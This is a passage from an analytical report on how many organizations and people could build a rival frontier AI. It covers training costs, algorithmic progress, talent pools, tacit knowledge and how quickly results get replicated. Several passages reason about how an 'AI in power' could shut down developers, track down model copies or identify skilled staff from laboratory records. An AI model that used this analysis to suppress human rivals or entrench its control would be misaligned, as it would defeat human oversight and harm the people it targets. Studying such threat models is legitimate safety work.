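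The objections seem stronger for nearly all of today's users. Someone who adapts a small Qwen model to sort customer complaints is no closer to building a rival AI than any other programmer. Open weights make a bigger difference to organizations that already have chips, such as the 100 to 400 owners with enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Many of these have no strong model of their own, and starting from an open one would save them months of work and a lot of compute. In the notation N(C, T), open weights mostly shorten the time *t* for actors who already have computing power. That would change as soon as someone released a model that was dangerous without further training.

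### Why nobody can recall released weights

A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can suspend a customer or switch the model off. An open-weight model runs on the user's computer and needs no contact with the developer. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but this doesn't affect the copies people have already saved. There is no complete list of who has a copy, because the site's download counts do not identify individual people and anyone with the files can copy them and pass them on.

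In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network, and they kept spreading despite Meta's takedown requests. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, but according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, the signatories acknowledged that developers have less control over a model's use after releasing it.

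Users can therefore keep a model after its developer disappears. If an AI in power shut down Z.ai, the company could not build a successor to GLM-5.3, but to stop people from using the existing model, the AI would still have to find every copy or control the hardware that could run one. The model would fall further behind newer systems without becoming useless. Of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in mid-2026, thirteen dated from 2022.

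## How fast the group grows as costs fall

An organization that cannot download a strong enough model has to train one, and training a model of any given quality gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, which means the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, and conclude that cheaper training benefits both small and large developers, but that the large ones can stay ahead.

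### Access and performance

Their model has two stages. Chips turn money into arithmetic operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. If i is the amount spent, f_h the hardware stage and f_a the algorithm stage, then

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Because both stages improve over time, a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. A given amount of money also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

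They illustrate this with a leading AI company, an ordinary firm with a moderate budget, and a private individual. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with a new capability, X. The leading company can afford it after one round of improvements, the firm after a second, and the individual after a third. By then, the company has moved well past X. The number of actors able to reach X has grown from zero to three, but only the company has ever been at the frontier.

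The size of the leader's advantage depends on how much capability extra compute buys. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. On this scale, a model's capability C is roughly

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and k is about 0.17. If two developers use equally good methods but one has ten times as much compute, the difference between their models is 0.17 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units. Better methods raise b for both and leave this gap unchanged. The frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.39 units is a little over eight months of progress. That is near the top of the four-to-eight-month range for the lag of open models. A follower whose compute never grew would need longer, about 16 months,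 to reach the leader's present level through better methods alone.

This calculation assumes that everyone has the same methods and that the tenfold gap stays tenfold. Pilz, Heim and Brown doubt both assumptions. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, an increase that few smaller developers could match. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's. Companies that make their own chips probably also pay less for compute. All of this favours the leaders, but followers catch up when a task has a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have scored above 99 percent since the early 2000s, and more compute barely improves them. General-purpose AI has shown no such ceiling so far.

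### Scharre's projection and what happened

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, put dollar figures on both effects in a report for CNAS. He assumed that the performance a dollar buys in chips doubles every 2.1 years and that algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every 8.4 months. Together these cut the cost of a fixed capability each year by a factor of

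2^(1/2.1) × 2^(12/8.4) ≈ 1.39 × 2.69 ≈ 3.7

Spending on the largest training runs was doubling about every ten months. If both trends continued, a final training run would cost the following amounts, in 2022 dollars.

| Year | New frontier model | Model equal to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | $50 million |
| 2024 | $300 million | $4 million |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | $250,000 |

Scharre concluded that a few rich companies would dominate the frontier, while any particular capability would spread widely within a few years.

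Scharre's cost projections for frontier models fit the biggest spender better than the other developers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. GPT-5 took very roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $140 million at the rental price of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Grok 4 would then have cost about $700 million, close to the $670 million that Scharre's trend implies for 2025. But OpenAI reached the frontier that summer for less than half of what Scharre had projected for 2024. His $1.5 billion figure for 2026 is harder to check because developers disclose little about their training runs.

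The projected costs for followers look about right. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run, in late 2024, at $5.6 million, and V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that scores about as well as GPT-4 did on MMLU, a broad exam covering school and professional subjects. According to Epoch AI, it used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which comes to roughly $660,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Scharre's trend gives a little under $1 million for 2025. However, OpenAI had much stronger models to help it prepare training data, so a newcomer would have had to spend more.

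Scharre expected developers without access to the newest chips to be two to three years behind the frontier if export controls worked perfectly. But the controls did not fully work, and the best Chinese developers are now only months behind.

### Current estimates of falling costs

Scharre gives a single figure for how fast algorithms improve, but estimates vary widely. The best-known, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues' newer estimate is sixfold, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute where Soares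 works. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales over the same eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year.

The last column of the table adds Scharre's 1.39-fold annual improvement in chips and shows what a model that costs $100 million today would cost in two years.

| Source of the estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Range | $100 million model after two years |
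|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scales | At most about 1.5× | – | $23 million |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | $5.7 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | $1.4 million |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | $520,000 |
| MIRI, author's expectation | 20× | 2–200× | $130,000 |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers find ways to use less compute to reach a level that somebody has already reached. For each score on Artificial Analysis' index, it took the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through their compute over time. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. These figures include gains from distillation, so they are more relevant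 to the access effect than the older ones. But they are too high for a follower who had no stronger model to learn from.

The data are also thin. Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differed only in size to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, and they had just three, all versions of Meta's Llama. The result is very sensitive to k because the annual gain is exp(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in b. The gain is fourfold based on the Llama 2 models and 20-fold based on the Llama 3.1 models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a criticism that this assumption could make the older estimate up to nine times too high. Training for particular benchmarks can also inflate the estimates.

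A more basic problem is that the gain from a better method may depend on how much compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher level. They conclude that past progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than small ones. If so, the cost of a fixed capability should fall more slowly as it gets lower, and a capability might spread from ten companies to a hundred much faster than from a thousand companies to individuals. But their largest experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger.

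These differences greatly affect long forecasts. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of progress ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year, warns that controlling AI through chips would probably become impossible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. Ignoring memory limits, a year's work on that card could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP run after about two years of progress at 60-fold a year, seven years at threefold, or 20 years at 1.5-fold.

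The trend in chip prices is less disputed. Scharre's source estimated that chip performance per dollar doubles every 1.6 to 2.9 years, a gain of 27 to 54 percent a year. That trend is based on launch prices, and buyers may not see the benefit while demand exceeds supply. The gains could also stop. Scharre cites a physical analysis projecting that ordinary chip designs will reach their limits between 2027 and 2035.

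A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $1 billion if the chips are rented, but buying the hardware costs about $5 billion. Neither figure includes failed experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says training compute for the largest models has grown fivefold a year, whereas Scharre used a seven-month doubling time, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Because chips are getting cheaper, these rates imply that spending rises 3.6-fold or 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI says that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, so current growth may be slower than either estimate.

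### How many more actors could pay

A simple model can turn these rates into a number of actors. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The number of actors with a training budget above x dollars is K × x^(−a), where K and a are constants.
2. The cost of the capability in question falls by a factor of g each year, and by the same factor for everyone.
3. Budgets stay the same.
4. Anyone with the money can get the chips.
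5. Anyone with the money also has the staff and the wish to train such a model.

If the capability costs c today, it will cost c × g^(−t) in t years. Putting that into the first assumption gives

number able to pay = K × (c × g^(−t))^(−a) = (number able to pay today) × g^(a × t)

The number of actors therefore grows by a factor of g^a each year. Suppose a is 1, so that ten times as many actors have a tenth of the budget, and g is 4, close to Scharre's value. Ten actors then become 40 after one year and 160 after two.

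The exponent a measures how quickly the number of actors rises as the required budget falls. Nobody seems to have estimated it for AI training budgets, but the ownership of chips offers a hint. By the rough estimates for late 2026, 10 to 20 owners could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and 100 to 400 could complete one fifty times smaller. The middle of each range gives

a ≈ ln(200/14) / ln(50) ≈ 0.7

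and the ends of the ranges give anything from 0.4 to 0.9. Epoch's mid-2025 list of models points the same way. Twelve developers had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and five had trained one above 5 × 10²⁵, which gives 0.5. Neither calculation uses budgets, and renters could raise a, because many companies that own no AI chips could afford a few million dollars.

The table starts with ten actors and shows how many could pay after two years.

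| Annual fall in cost (g) | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 20 | 26 | 40 | 80 |
| 4× | 40 | 70 | 160 | 640 |
| 8× | 80 | 180 | 640 | 5,100 |
| 28× | 280 | 1,100 | 7,800 | 220,000 |

The rows correspond roughly to Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale figure, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues, and MIRI. With a at 0.7 and g at 4, ten actors become about 70, which seems a more reasonable central case than 160. The largest numbers in the table are not credible, because the model doesn't limit growth when chips, engineers or interested organizations run out.

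The number able to pay rises faster if budgets also grow. If every budget grows by a factor of h a year, that number is multiplied by (g × h)^a each year. With g at 4, a at 0.7 and budgets growing by half each year (h = 1.5), it grows by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 2.6.

### The same model at the frontier

For a frontier model, the cost goes up instead of down. If it rises by a factor of r a year, the number able to pay changes by

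(h/r)^a

a year. Suppose eight organizations can afford a frontier run today, r is 2.4, and a is 1. If everyone's budget also grows 2.4-fold a year, there will still be eight in two years. If budgets grow only 1.5-fold there will be three, and if they grow threefold there will be twelve or thirteen. Better algorithms do not appear in this formula, because the leaders spend the savings on more capable models. The flat forecast for the number of models near the largest run rests on similar reasoning.

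Real budgets grow at different rates. If the leaders' spending outpaces everyone else's, the exponent a also falls, because fewer actors have budgets close to the largest. The exponent could rise if investors gave several new companies frontier-sized budgets.

The two cases together show how many organizations could match the frontier of some earlier date. A model that was at the frontier L years ago cost r^L times less than a frontier model does now, and its cost has since fallen by another factor of g^L. The number able to pay for it today is therefore

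(number able to pay for a frontier run) × (r × g)^(a × L)

With eight organizations at the frontier, r at 2.4, g at 4 and a at 0.7, about 40 organizations could afford to match last year's frontier and about 190 could afford to match the frontier of two years ago. If the number at the frontier stays constant, these two numbers do too. The number of organizations one year behind could then stay at about 40 for a decade, even though the models they could build would be far more powerful each year.

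### Limits other than money

Far fewer organizations train large models than could afford to. Perhaps 100 to 400 owners have enough chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but probably only 13 to about 20 developers have completed one. Most of the others presumably have more profitable uses for their hardware. As costs fall, companies also have less commercial reason to reproduce an old capability, because by the time they can afford to match a two-year-old model, they can usually download a newer one for free. Lack of interest therefore limits the number of developers more than anything else at present, but interest could also change faster than the other limits. For example, a government that lost access to foreign models might start a project within months.

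The supply of skilled staff would be the next limit. The frontier laboratories' present staff could form about 30 teams if each needs ten experienced leaders, or 67 if each needs only 150 technical staff. If the number of actors started at ten and quadrupled every year, it would pass 30 in less than ten months and 67 after about 16. From then on, the number of teams could grow only as fast as people learn the work or as teams get smaller. The available figures suggest that the AI workforce outside the laboratories grows by only around 10 percent a year.

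The supply of chips matters less for a fixed capability because each run needs fewer of them every year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run that needs 145,000 H100s today will need about 16,000 in two years. The 160 actors in the first example would then need 2.6 million in total, half of what everyone outside the six largest owners held at the end of 2025. That is possible but would leave little for anything else. Supply limits the group much more at the frontier, where the number of chips per run keeps rising.

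The number of builders cannot exceed the lowest of these limits, and it is probably lower, because the money, chips and experienced people are often in different organizations. For a capability that costs tens of millions of dollars today, a few dozen capable and interested organizations in two years seems more plausible than 160.

### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems take over part of the research and engineering, each developer needs fewer people, so the same pool of skilled people could staff more developers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the figure is accurate and supervision took no time, a team of 111 could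 now do what used to take 150 people. The frontier laboratories' technical staff could then fill 90 teams instead of 67.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI claimed the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

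Both companies were assessing their own products. In a more independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since, but the result fits OpenAI's description of a system that works well when somebody else chooses the problem.

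This suggests that AI systems are replacing the more plentiful skills first. If these systems do most of the engineering but a team still needs ten experienced people to decide what to try, the limit stays at 30 teams. Each team would be smaller and cheaper, which would help a start-up with good leaders but do little for a company that has chips and nobody who has run a large project. The number of possible teams would grow much faster if AI systems learned to choose good experiments, because a newcomer could then rent both the chips and the systems that decide how to use them.

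Automated research could also widen the leaders' advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that developers with the most compute could run more AI researchers, and more capable ones, and use them to make their own training still more efficient. The leaders can use a new model internally before anyone else has it, and they need not publish what it discovers. On Ho and colleagues' scale, if the leaders' methods improved tenfold a year while everyone else's improved sixfold, the gap would grow by

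0.17 × ln(10/6) ≈ 0.09 units a year

That would add about two months to the followers' lag each year, even if their spending kept pace.

Research also requires experiments, and the leaders have the most compute for those. In a review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers found that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the biggest past algorithmic advances. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch says that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A newcomer with a thousand AI researchers and few chips might generate plenty of ideas but be unable to tell which ones work.

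The same shortage of compute could hold back the leaders too. Some researchers expect better AI to find better research methods, which would in turn produce better AI. In the usual model, this process accelerates if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of training. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, according to a review by Epoch AI. The reviewer thinks a shortage of compute will probably prevent a runaway acceleration, but gives about a 15 percent chance to something like a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. By Ho and colleagues' formula, that would raise capability by 1.9 units with no extra training compute, as much as the frontier has recently gained in three and a half years. A laboratory that achieved this and kept its methods secret would be far ahead of every follower.

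## Whether the group is bounded, identifiable and closed to newcomers

A few hundred people have led part of a frontier training run, and several million could probably learn to do useful work on one within five years. So the people who could build a rival AI may be a small profession or a large share of the world's engineers, depending on who is counted. They are a workable category only if they are bounded, identifiable and closed to newcomers.

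### How many would have to stop

Both counts have an upper limit, since the number of engineers in the world is finite. But this limit matters less than it seems, because one sufficient team could build a rival AI. Suppose every government banned training frontier models and 99 percent of the people in each group obeyed. The table shows how many people would ignore the ban and how many teams of 150 they could staff if each person could do any job.

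| Group | Rough size | People who ignore the ban | Teams of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff near the frontier | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Deep-learning researchers and engineers outside China | 230,000 | 2,300 | 15 |
| People who develop AI systems for a living | 1.5 million | 15,000 | 100 |
| Latent pool, given five years | 4 million | 40,000 | 266 |

For no team to remain in a group of n people, the share who obey has to be greater than

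1 − 150/n

The share of people who must follow the rules is 98.5 percent for the laboratories' technical staff, 99.93 percent for deep-learning specialists and 99.99 percent for everyone who develops AI. Each tenfold increase in the group's size cuts the tolerable share of rule-breakers to a tenth.

The table makes forming a team look too easy. The 2,300 specialists would live in dozens of countries and would have to find each other, agree to break the law and get thousands of chips. Most people in the bottom two rows would also have a lot to learn first. But if AI tools reduced the team needed to 50 people, even the 100 laboratory staff in the top row could form two teams.

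The number of people who could build frontier AI depends most on whether a team needs people who have led a large training run. If 300 people have done so and 99 percent of them obeyed a ban, three would be left. A team that needed ten such people could not form from any of the groups in the table, however many engineers were willing to join. So the number of capable people is meaningfully limited only if that experience is hard to replace, which depends on how fast newcomers can acquire it.

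### Telling members from everyone else

Suppose that 8,000 of the 1.6 million AI professionals in Interface's data have the skills to work on a rival AI. An outsider tries to identify them with a rule that selects 95 percent of the capable people and 1 percent of the others.

capable people selected: 0.95 × 8,000 = 7,600

others selected: 0.01 × 1,592,000 = 15,920

The rule selects about 23,500 people, and only 32 percent of them have the skills. Wrong selections outnumber correct ones because there are 199 professionals without the skills for every one who has them, and a small error rate across such a large group still adds many people. The rule also misses 400 capable people, enough for two teams of 150.

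A stricter rule would wrongly include fewer people but miss more capable ones. If the outsider checked everyone selected again, using a second rule with the same error rates but independent errors, about 7,400 people would pass, and 98 percent of them would have the skills. But the number of capable people missed would rise to 780, enough for five teams. A looser rule would miss fewer capable people but wrongly include many more people without the skills.

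These error rates are optimistic. The résumé classifier that Schons and colleagues built for their search of IT consultancies found 79 percent of the machine-learning experts in its test set and wrongly accepted 7.4 percent of the others. Applied to the same 1.6 million people, it would miss nearly 1,700 skilled people and select about 124,000 people, 5 percent of whom would have the skills. In the test set, about four in five of the people it accepted were experts, because the researchers had deliberately included many experts (153 of the 585 résumés).

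The wording of a rule can matter as much as its design. One of the language models that Schons and colleagues tested found 76 percent of the experts with one set of instructions and 7 percent with another. The final estimates also depend heavily on how common the researchers expect experts to be. At OpenAI, three language models flagged 397, 454 and 845 people as experts. The researchers combined these results using a statistical model with the starting assumption that about 1 percent of staff qualify at a company of that size, which is reasonable for a consultancy. This reduced the estimate to 96 of 6,500 employees.

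Even if the language models had classified everyone correctly, the resulting group would have differed slightly from the people needed to build frontier AI. Schons and colleagues wanted people who could design and train a model from scratch. Their instructions excluded people who worked only on operations or on programming the chips, but a frontier training run needs both kinds of work.

The calculation treats the missed people as a random sample, which they are unlikely to be. Everyone on a secret government project may lack a public profile. A rule based on public information would then miss the whole team, and a second rule based on similar information would probably miss the same people. The team's members would already work together, whereas most of 400 capable people scattered at random around the world would not know each other.

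Leaving countries out of the data has a similar effect. Schons and colleagues searched only in English and relied on LinkedIn and a business database, so they probably undercounted people outside the West. If a quarter of the 8,000 capable people worked in China, a rule that relied on data without Chinese profiles would miss 2,000 of them, even if it classified everyone else correctly.

People who move into or out of the field are hard to classify. A physicist who joined a laboratory last year may have a résumé that is mostly about physics, while an engineer who trained language models in 2023 may now work at a bank. The engineer's knowledge is going out of date, but they could probably relearn the work much faster than a beginner could learn it.

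An AI in power might have much better information than résumés. With access to all of the laboratories' records of who worked on their models, it could identify their current staff almost perfectly. It could not identify the latent pool from any records, because those people have not yet learned the skills and many have never thought about learning them. At most, it could pick out people with a suitable education, including millions who will never work on AI.

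### Skills that nobody has written down

The few hundred people with experience of large runs would be a closed group if newcomers could learn the work only from them. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which exists in people's skills and judgment rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it. They conclude that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original process of invention.

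Part of their evidence comes from interviews with American designers. *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie's later book version of the study, reports the designers as saying that a recruit with a background in the right kind of physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One of them put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another estimated about seventy. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, says that by 1995 there were no more than a few dozen, and that the number was falling quickly as people retired.

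The rest of the evidence is historical, and it suggests that written instructions are not enough to copy a weapon quickly. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design, some of the best physicists in Europe and its government's full support, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed. The leader of the Soviet design team first asked for 70 people, which his superiors thought was a lot, but he needed many times that number. Britain took five years, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project.

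Later programs were no faster. By MacKenzie's dates, France took about five years to reach its first test, China nine and India ten. These times are hard to compare because the countries differed in wealth and urgency. They also had to build an industry to produce the material as well as learn to design the weapon. So a slow program is only weak evidence that design skills were scarce.

MacKenzie also gives two reasons for caution. American designers described their judgment as irreplaceable while they were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in saying so. And every foreign program's first test seems to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if the work depended so heavily on skills that only experienced designers could teach.

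Frontier AI also involves tacit knowledge, especially the judgment that people acquire mostly on very large training runs. But much more of the work is in a form that people can copy. MacKenzie remarks that copying a computer program is far easier than writing one, and a training method is mostly a computer program. AI engineers can also practise in a way that weapons designers could not, by running small experiments all day and seeing the results within hours.

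Anthropic's growth is hard to reconcile with a five-year apprenticeship. Its staff grew more than fivefold in 21 months, so at least 82 percent had been there less than two years, and the company built some of the world's best models during that time. Many of the new employees had experience from other laboratories, but there were not enough experienced people in the world to fill all those jobs, so the company must have trained a lot of its staff quickly.

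### The view that the knowledge is already widespread

Some people who follow AI closely hold almost the opposite view to MacKenzie and Spinardi's. They think thousands of engineers already know roughly how to build very powerful AI, and that most of them lack only the chips and a reason to try. On this view, AI methods tend to be simple once found, and the range of designs worth trying keeps narrowing.

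For example, current models struggle to keep learning over a task that takes weeks. Engineers know of several possible remedies, such as having the model summarize its earlier work, giving it searchable notes, or training it on longer tasks. They don't know which combination will work, but someone with enough computing power could test one after another. People also foresaw the outlines of several past advances before anyone had made them work. By about 2020, some people outside the leading laboratories expected that models would keep improving as they got larger and that training by trial and error would help them reason.

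An extreme amount of computing power could replace almost all of the skill. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of how it works, and a fairly simple program might imitate evolution in a large simulated world. Nobody has nearly enough computing power to do this today, but if chips kept getting cheaper for several decades, a person with little expertise might be able to.

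This argument is persuasive for general ideas but much less so for working systems. People remember predictions that came true more easily than ones that failed, so their memories of predicting an advance are weak evidence. Even a correct prediction leaves most of the work undone. The leading laboratories spend most of their computing power on experiments, and they would be unlikely to do so if knowing the general idea were enough.

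In a forum post about scenarios in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AI, Bergal doubts that secrecy would keep the missing details inside the laboratories. She thinks large organizations are poorly equipped to protect their software from determined and well-funded outsiders. Researchers also like to work where they can share their results, which gives these organizations a reason to keep publishing. Laboratories have become more secretive in recent years, but researchers still take what they know to new employers.

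One reply to Bergal is that the group may never have time to grow, because one of the first few actors able to build a superintelligence will probably do so, and change everything, before many others can. A commenter answered that laws or fear might hold capable actors back. If each had only a 1 percent chance of going ahead, there would be around a hundred of them by the time one did, so the ability would already be fairly common when the first superintelligence appeared. If the first capable actor built one immediately, the others would be at least slightly behind, though perhaps only by months.

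### What happens when a field loses its experts

Economists have measured how research fields recover after losing experts, which gives some idea of how replaceable those experts are. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked at areas of the life sciences in which a leading researcher had died. They began with 12,935 elite scientists, roughly 5 percent of the relevant workforce, chosen for achievements such as large grants, highly cited papers, patents and prizes. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of these scientists died while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

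For each of the 452, Azoulay and colleagues found the papers the scientist had led in the last five years of life. They then used subject keywords and the words in titles and abstracts to find other papers on the same topics. This let them define small subfields without relying on who had worked with or cited whom. They compared each subfield with similar ones in which an equally eminent scientist had not died, so that general trends in science would affect both equally.

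After a scientist's death, their collaborators published much less in the subfield, but other researchers published more. Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase at 8.6 percent in an earlier version of the paper. Most of the new work came from people in other fields rather than the dead scientist's direct competitors. It drew on different earlier research and was unusually likely to become highly cited.

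The newcomers had apparently stayed away to avoid challenging a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that the stars used their influence over funding or journals to keep people out. Fewer outsiders entered when the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or held positions that let them restrict funding and publication.

This is evidence that a research field can have capable people waiting just outside it. The life-science workforce in the study was about 260,000 people, similar to the number of deep-learning researchers and engineers outside China. However, each subfield lost only one leading scientist, nearly everyone else stayed, and newcomers could read the scientist's published methods. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where expensive equipment lets a few large teams dominate the field. They give particle physics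 as an example, and frontier AI is now much more like particle physics than like most of biology. An outsider can start work on a good idea about cells in an ordinary laboratory, whereas finding out whether a training idea works at full scale requires a cluster.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, studied a much larger and more sudden loss. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many of their staff and others none. During the Second World War, bombing destroyed university buildings just as unevenly. Waldinger used these two shocks, both from outside science, to compare the effects of losing people and losing facilities.

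When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and had still not recovered in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect was temporary. Losing outstanding scientists did the most harm.

The departments Waldinger studied recovered badly, while the subfields Azoulay studied attracted new people and did well. The results differ partly because a university that loses its best physicists can decline for decades while physics continues elsewhere, and many of the dismissed German scientists went on working in other countries. It matters little which organization builds a rival AI, so the recovery of a whole field is the better comparison. Waldinger's results suggest that a particular laboratory could lose its lead for a long time if its best researchers left.

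Equipment probably matters more, relative to people, in AI than it did in 1930s physics. A physics department at that time could resume work in a borrowed building, but an AI laboratory cannot train a frontier model on office computers. Losing 10 percent of its chips would probably hurt an AI company more than losing 10 percent of its buildings hurt a German university.

Neither study covers a field that lost most of its experts everywhere at once. The outsiders in the life sciences could still attend conferences, ask questions and hire people who knew the old methods. If nobody with experience of frontier AI were available, newcomers would have to rely on papers, software and whatever models they had already downloaded. This resembles the Soviet attempt to work from a written description, although the written record in AI is far more complete and much of it can be run on a computer.

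### Repeating what somebody else has done

Recent cases in AI show how quickly capable teams can repeat a result without help from the people who first achieved it. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only its general design. DeepMind published the details in July 2021, the same day the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI, reading from a chart, reports that RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent and AlphaFold 2 about 90 percent on a standard measure of accuracy from an international prediction contest.

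The academics trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took roughly half as much computing power as AlphaFold 2, so lack of money did not stop them. They were also already experts on proteins, so they only had to learn what DeepMind had done.

Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, and several other laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the basic method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. These intervals slightly understate how far behind the followers were, because OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

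Knowing that something is possible can save a lot of work. Laboratories that wanted a model to reason had to choose among many approaches, any of which might have failed, until they learned from o1 that at least one worked and got some idea of what the result looked like. People trying to build a second superintelligence would have the same advantage.

But these were all existing teams with chips, software and experienced staff, so none of the cases shows how long newcomers would need. xAI, which took about two years, is a better guide, although it could hire experienced people. A new team with experienced engineers, chips, open-weight models and the published research, but nobody who had led a frontier run, would probably need one to three years to match today's best models. This is a guess, and the team would need longer without an open-weight model to start from.

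AI tools could shorten the time newcomers need to join the group. In the summer of 2025, Schons and colleagues gave agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 a three-day programming task that consultancies had also been given. The agents scored between 30 and 40 percent in every run, while the three best consultancies scored above 90 percent. A year later, newer agents did all the engineering in a test on two unpublished papers. Newcomers can therefore already get a lot of help with programming, though much less with research judgment.

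On this evidence, newcomers cannot join the group of people able to build frontier AI within about a year, but they can within five. Both periods would be several times longer for the weapons designers, who said they needed ten years to train a successor.

### Organizations, chip owners and downloaders

Organizations at the frontier meet more of these criteria than people do. There are about seven or eight of them, and the number of models near the frontier will probably stay roughly flat. Nearly all publicize their models, so anyone can list the organizations, apart from a possible secret project. The group is closed to newcomers for only about two years, because a rich entrant with experienced staff could join it in that time. If the group is defined by a fixed capability instead of the frontier, it does not stay bounded for long, because the number of organizations that could afford to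 reach that capability may more than double every year.

The number of compute owners has the firmest limit, with at most about 40 able to do the largest runs at the end of 2025. The largest owners are also easy to identify, because a data center that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. Renters and buyers of smuggled chips are much harder to identify. Entry is slow while chips are scarce, but factories make more every year, so a limit based on today's stock will not hold for runs of a given size.

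The number of people who can use open-weight models has no useful limit, nobody has a list of them, and a newcomer can join in the time it takes to download a file. Fewer people can retrain the largest open models, but they too can rent the chips for a week without appearing on any list of AI developers.

| Group | Bounded | Identifiable | Closed to entry |
|---|---|---|---|
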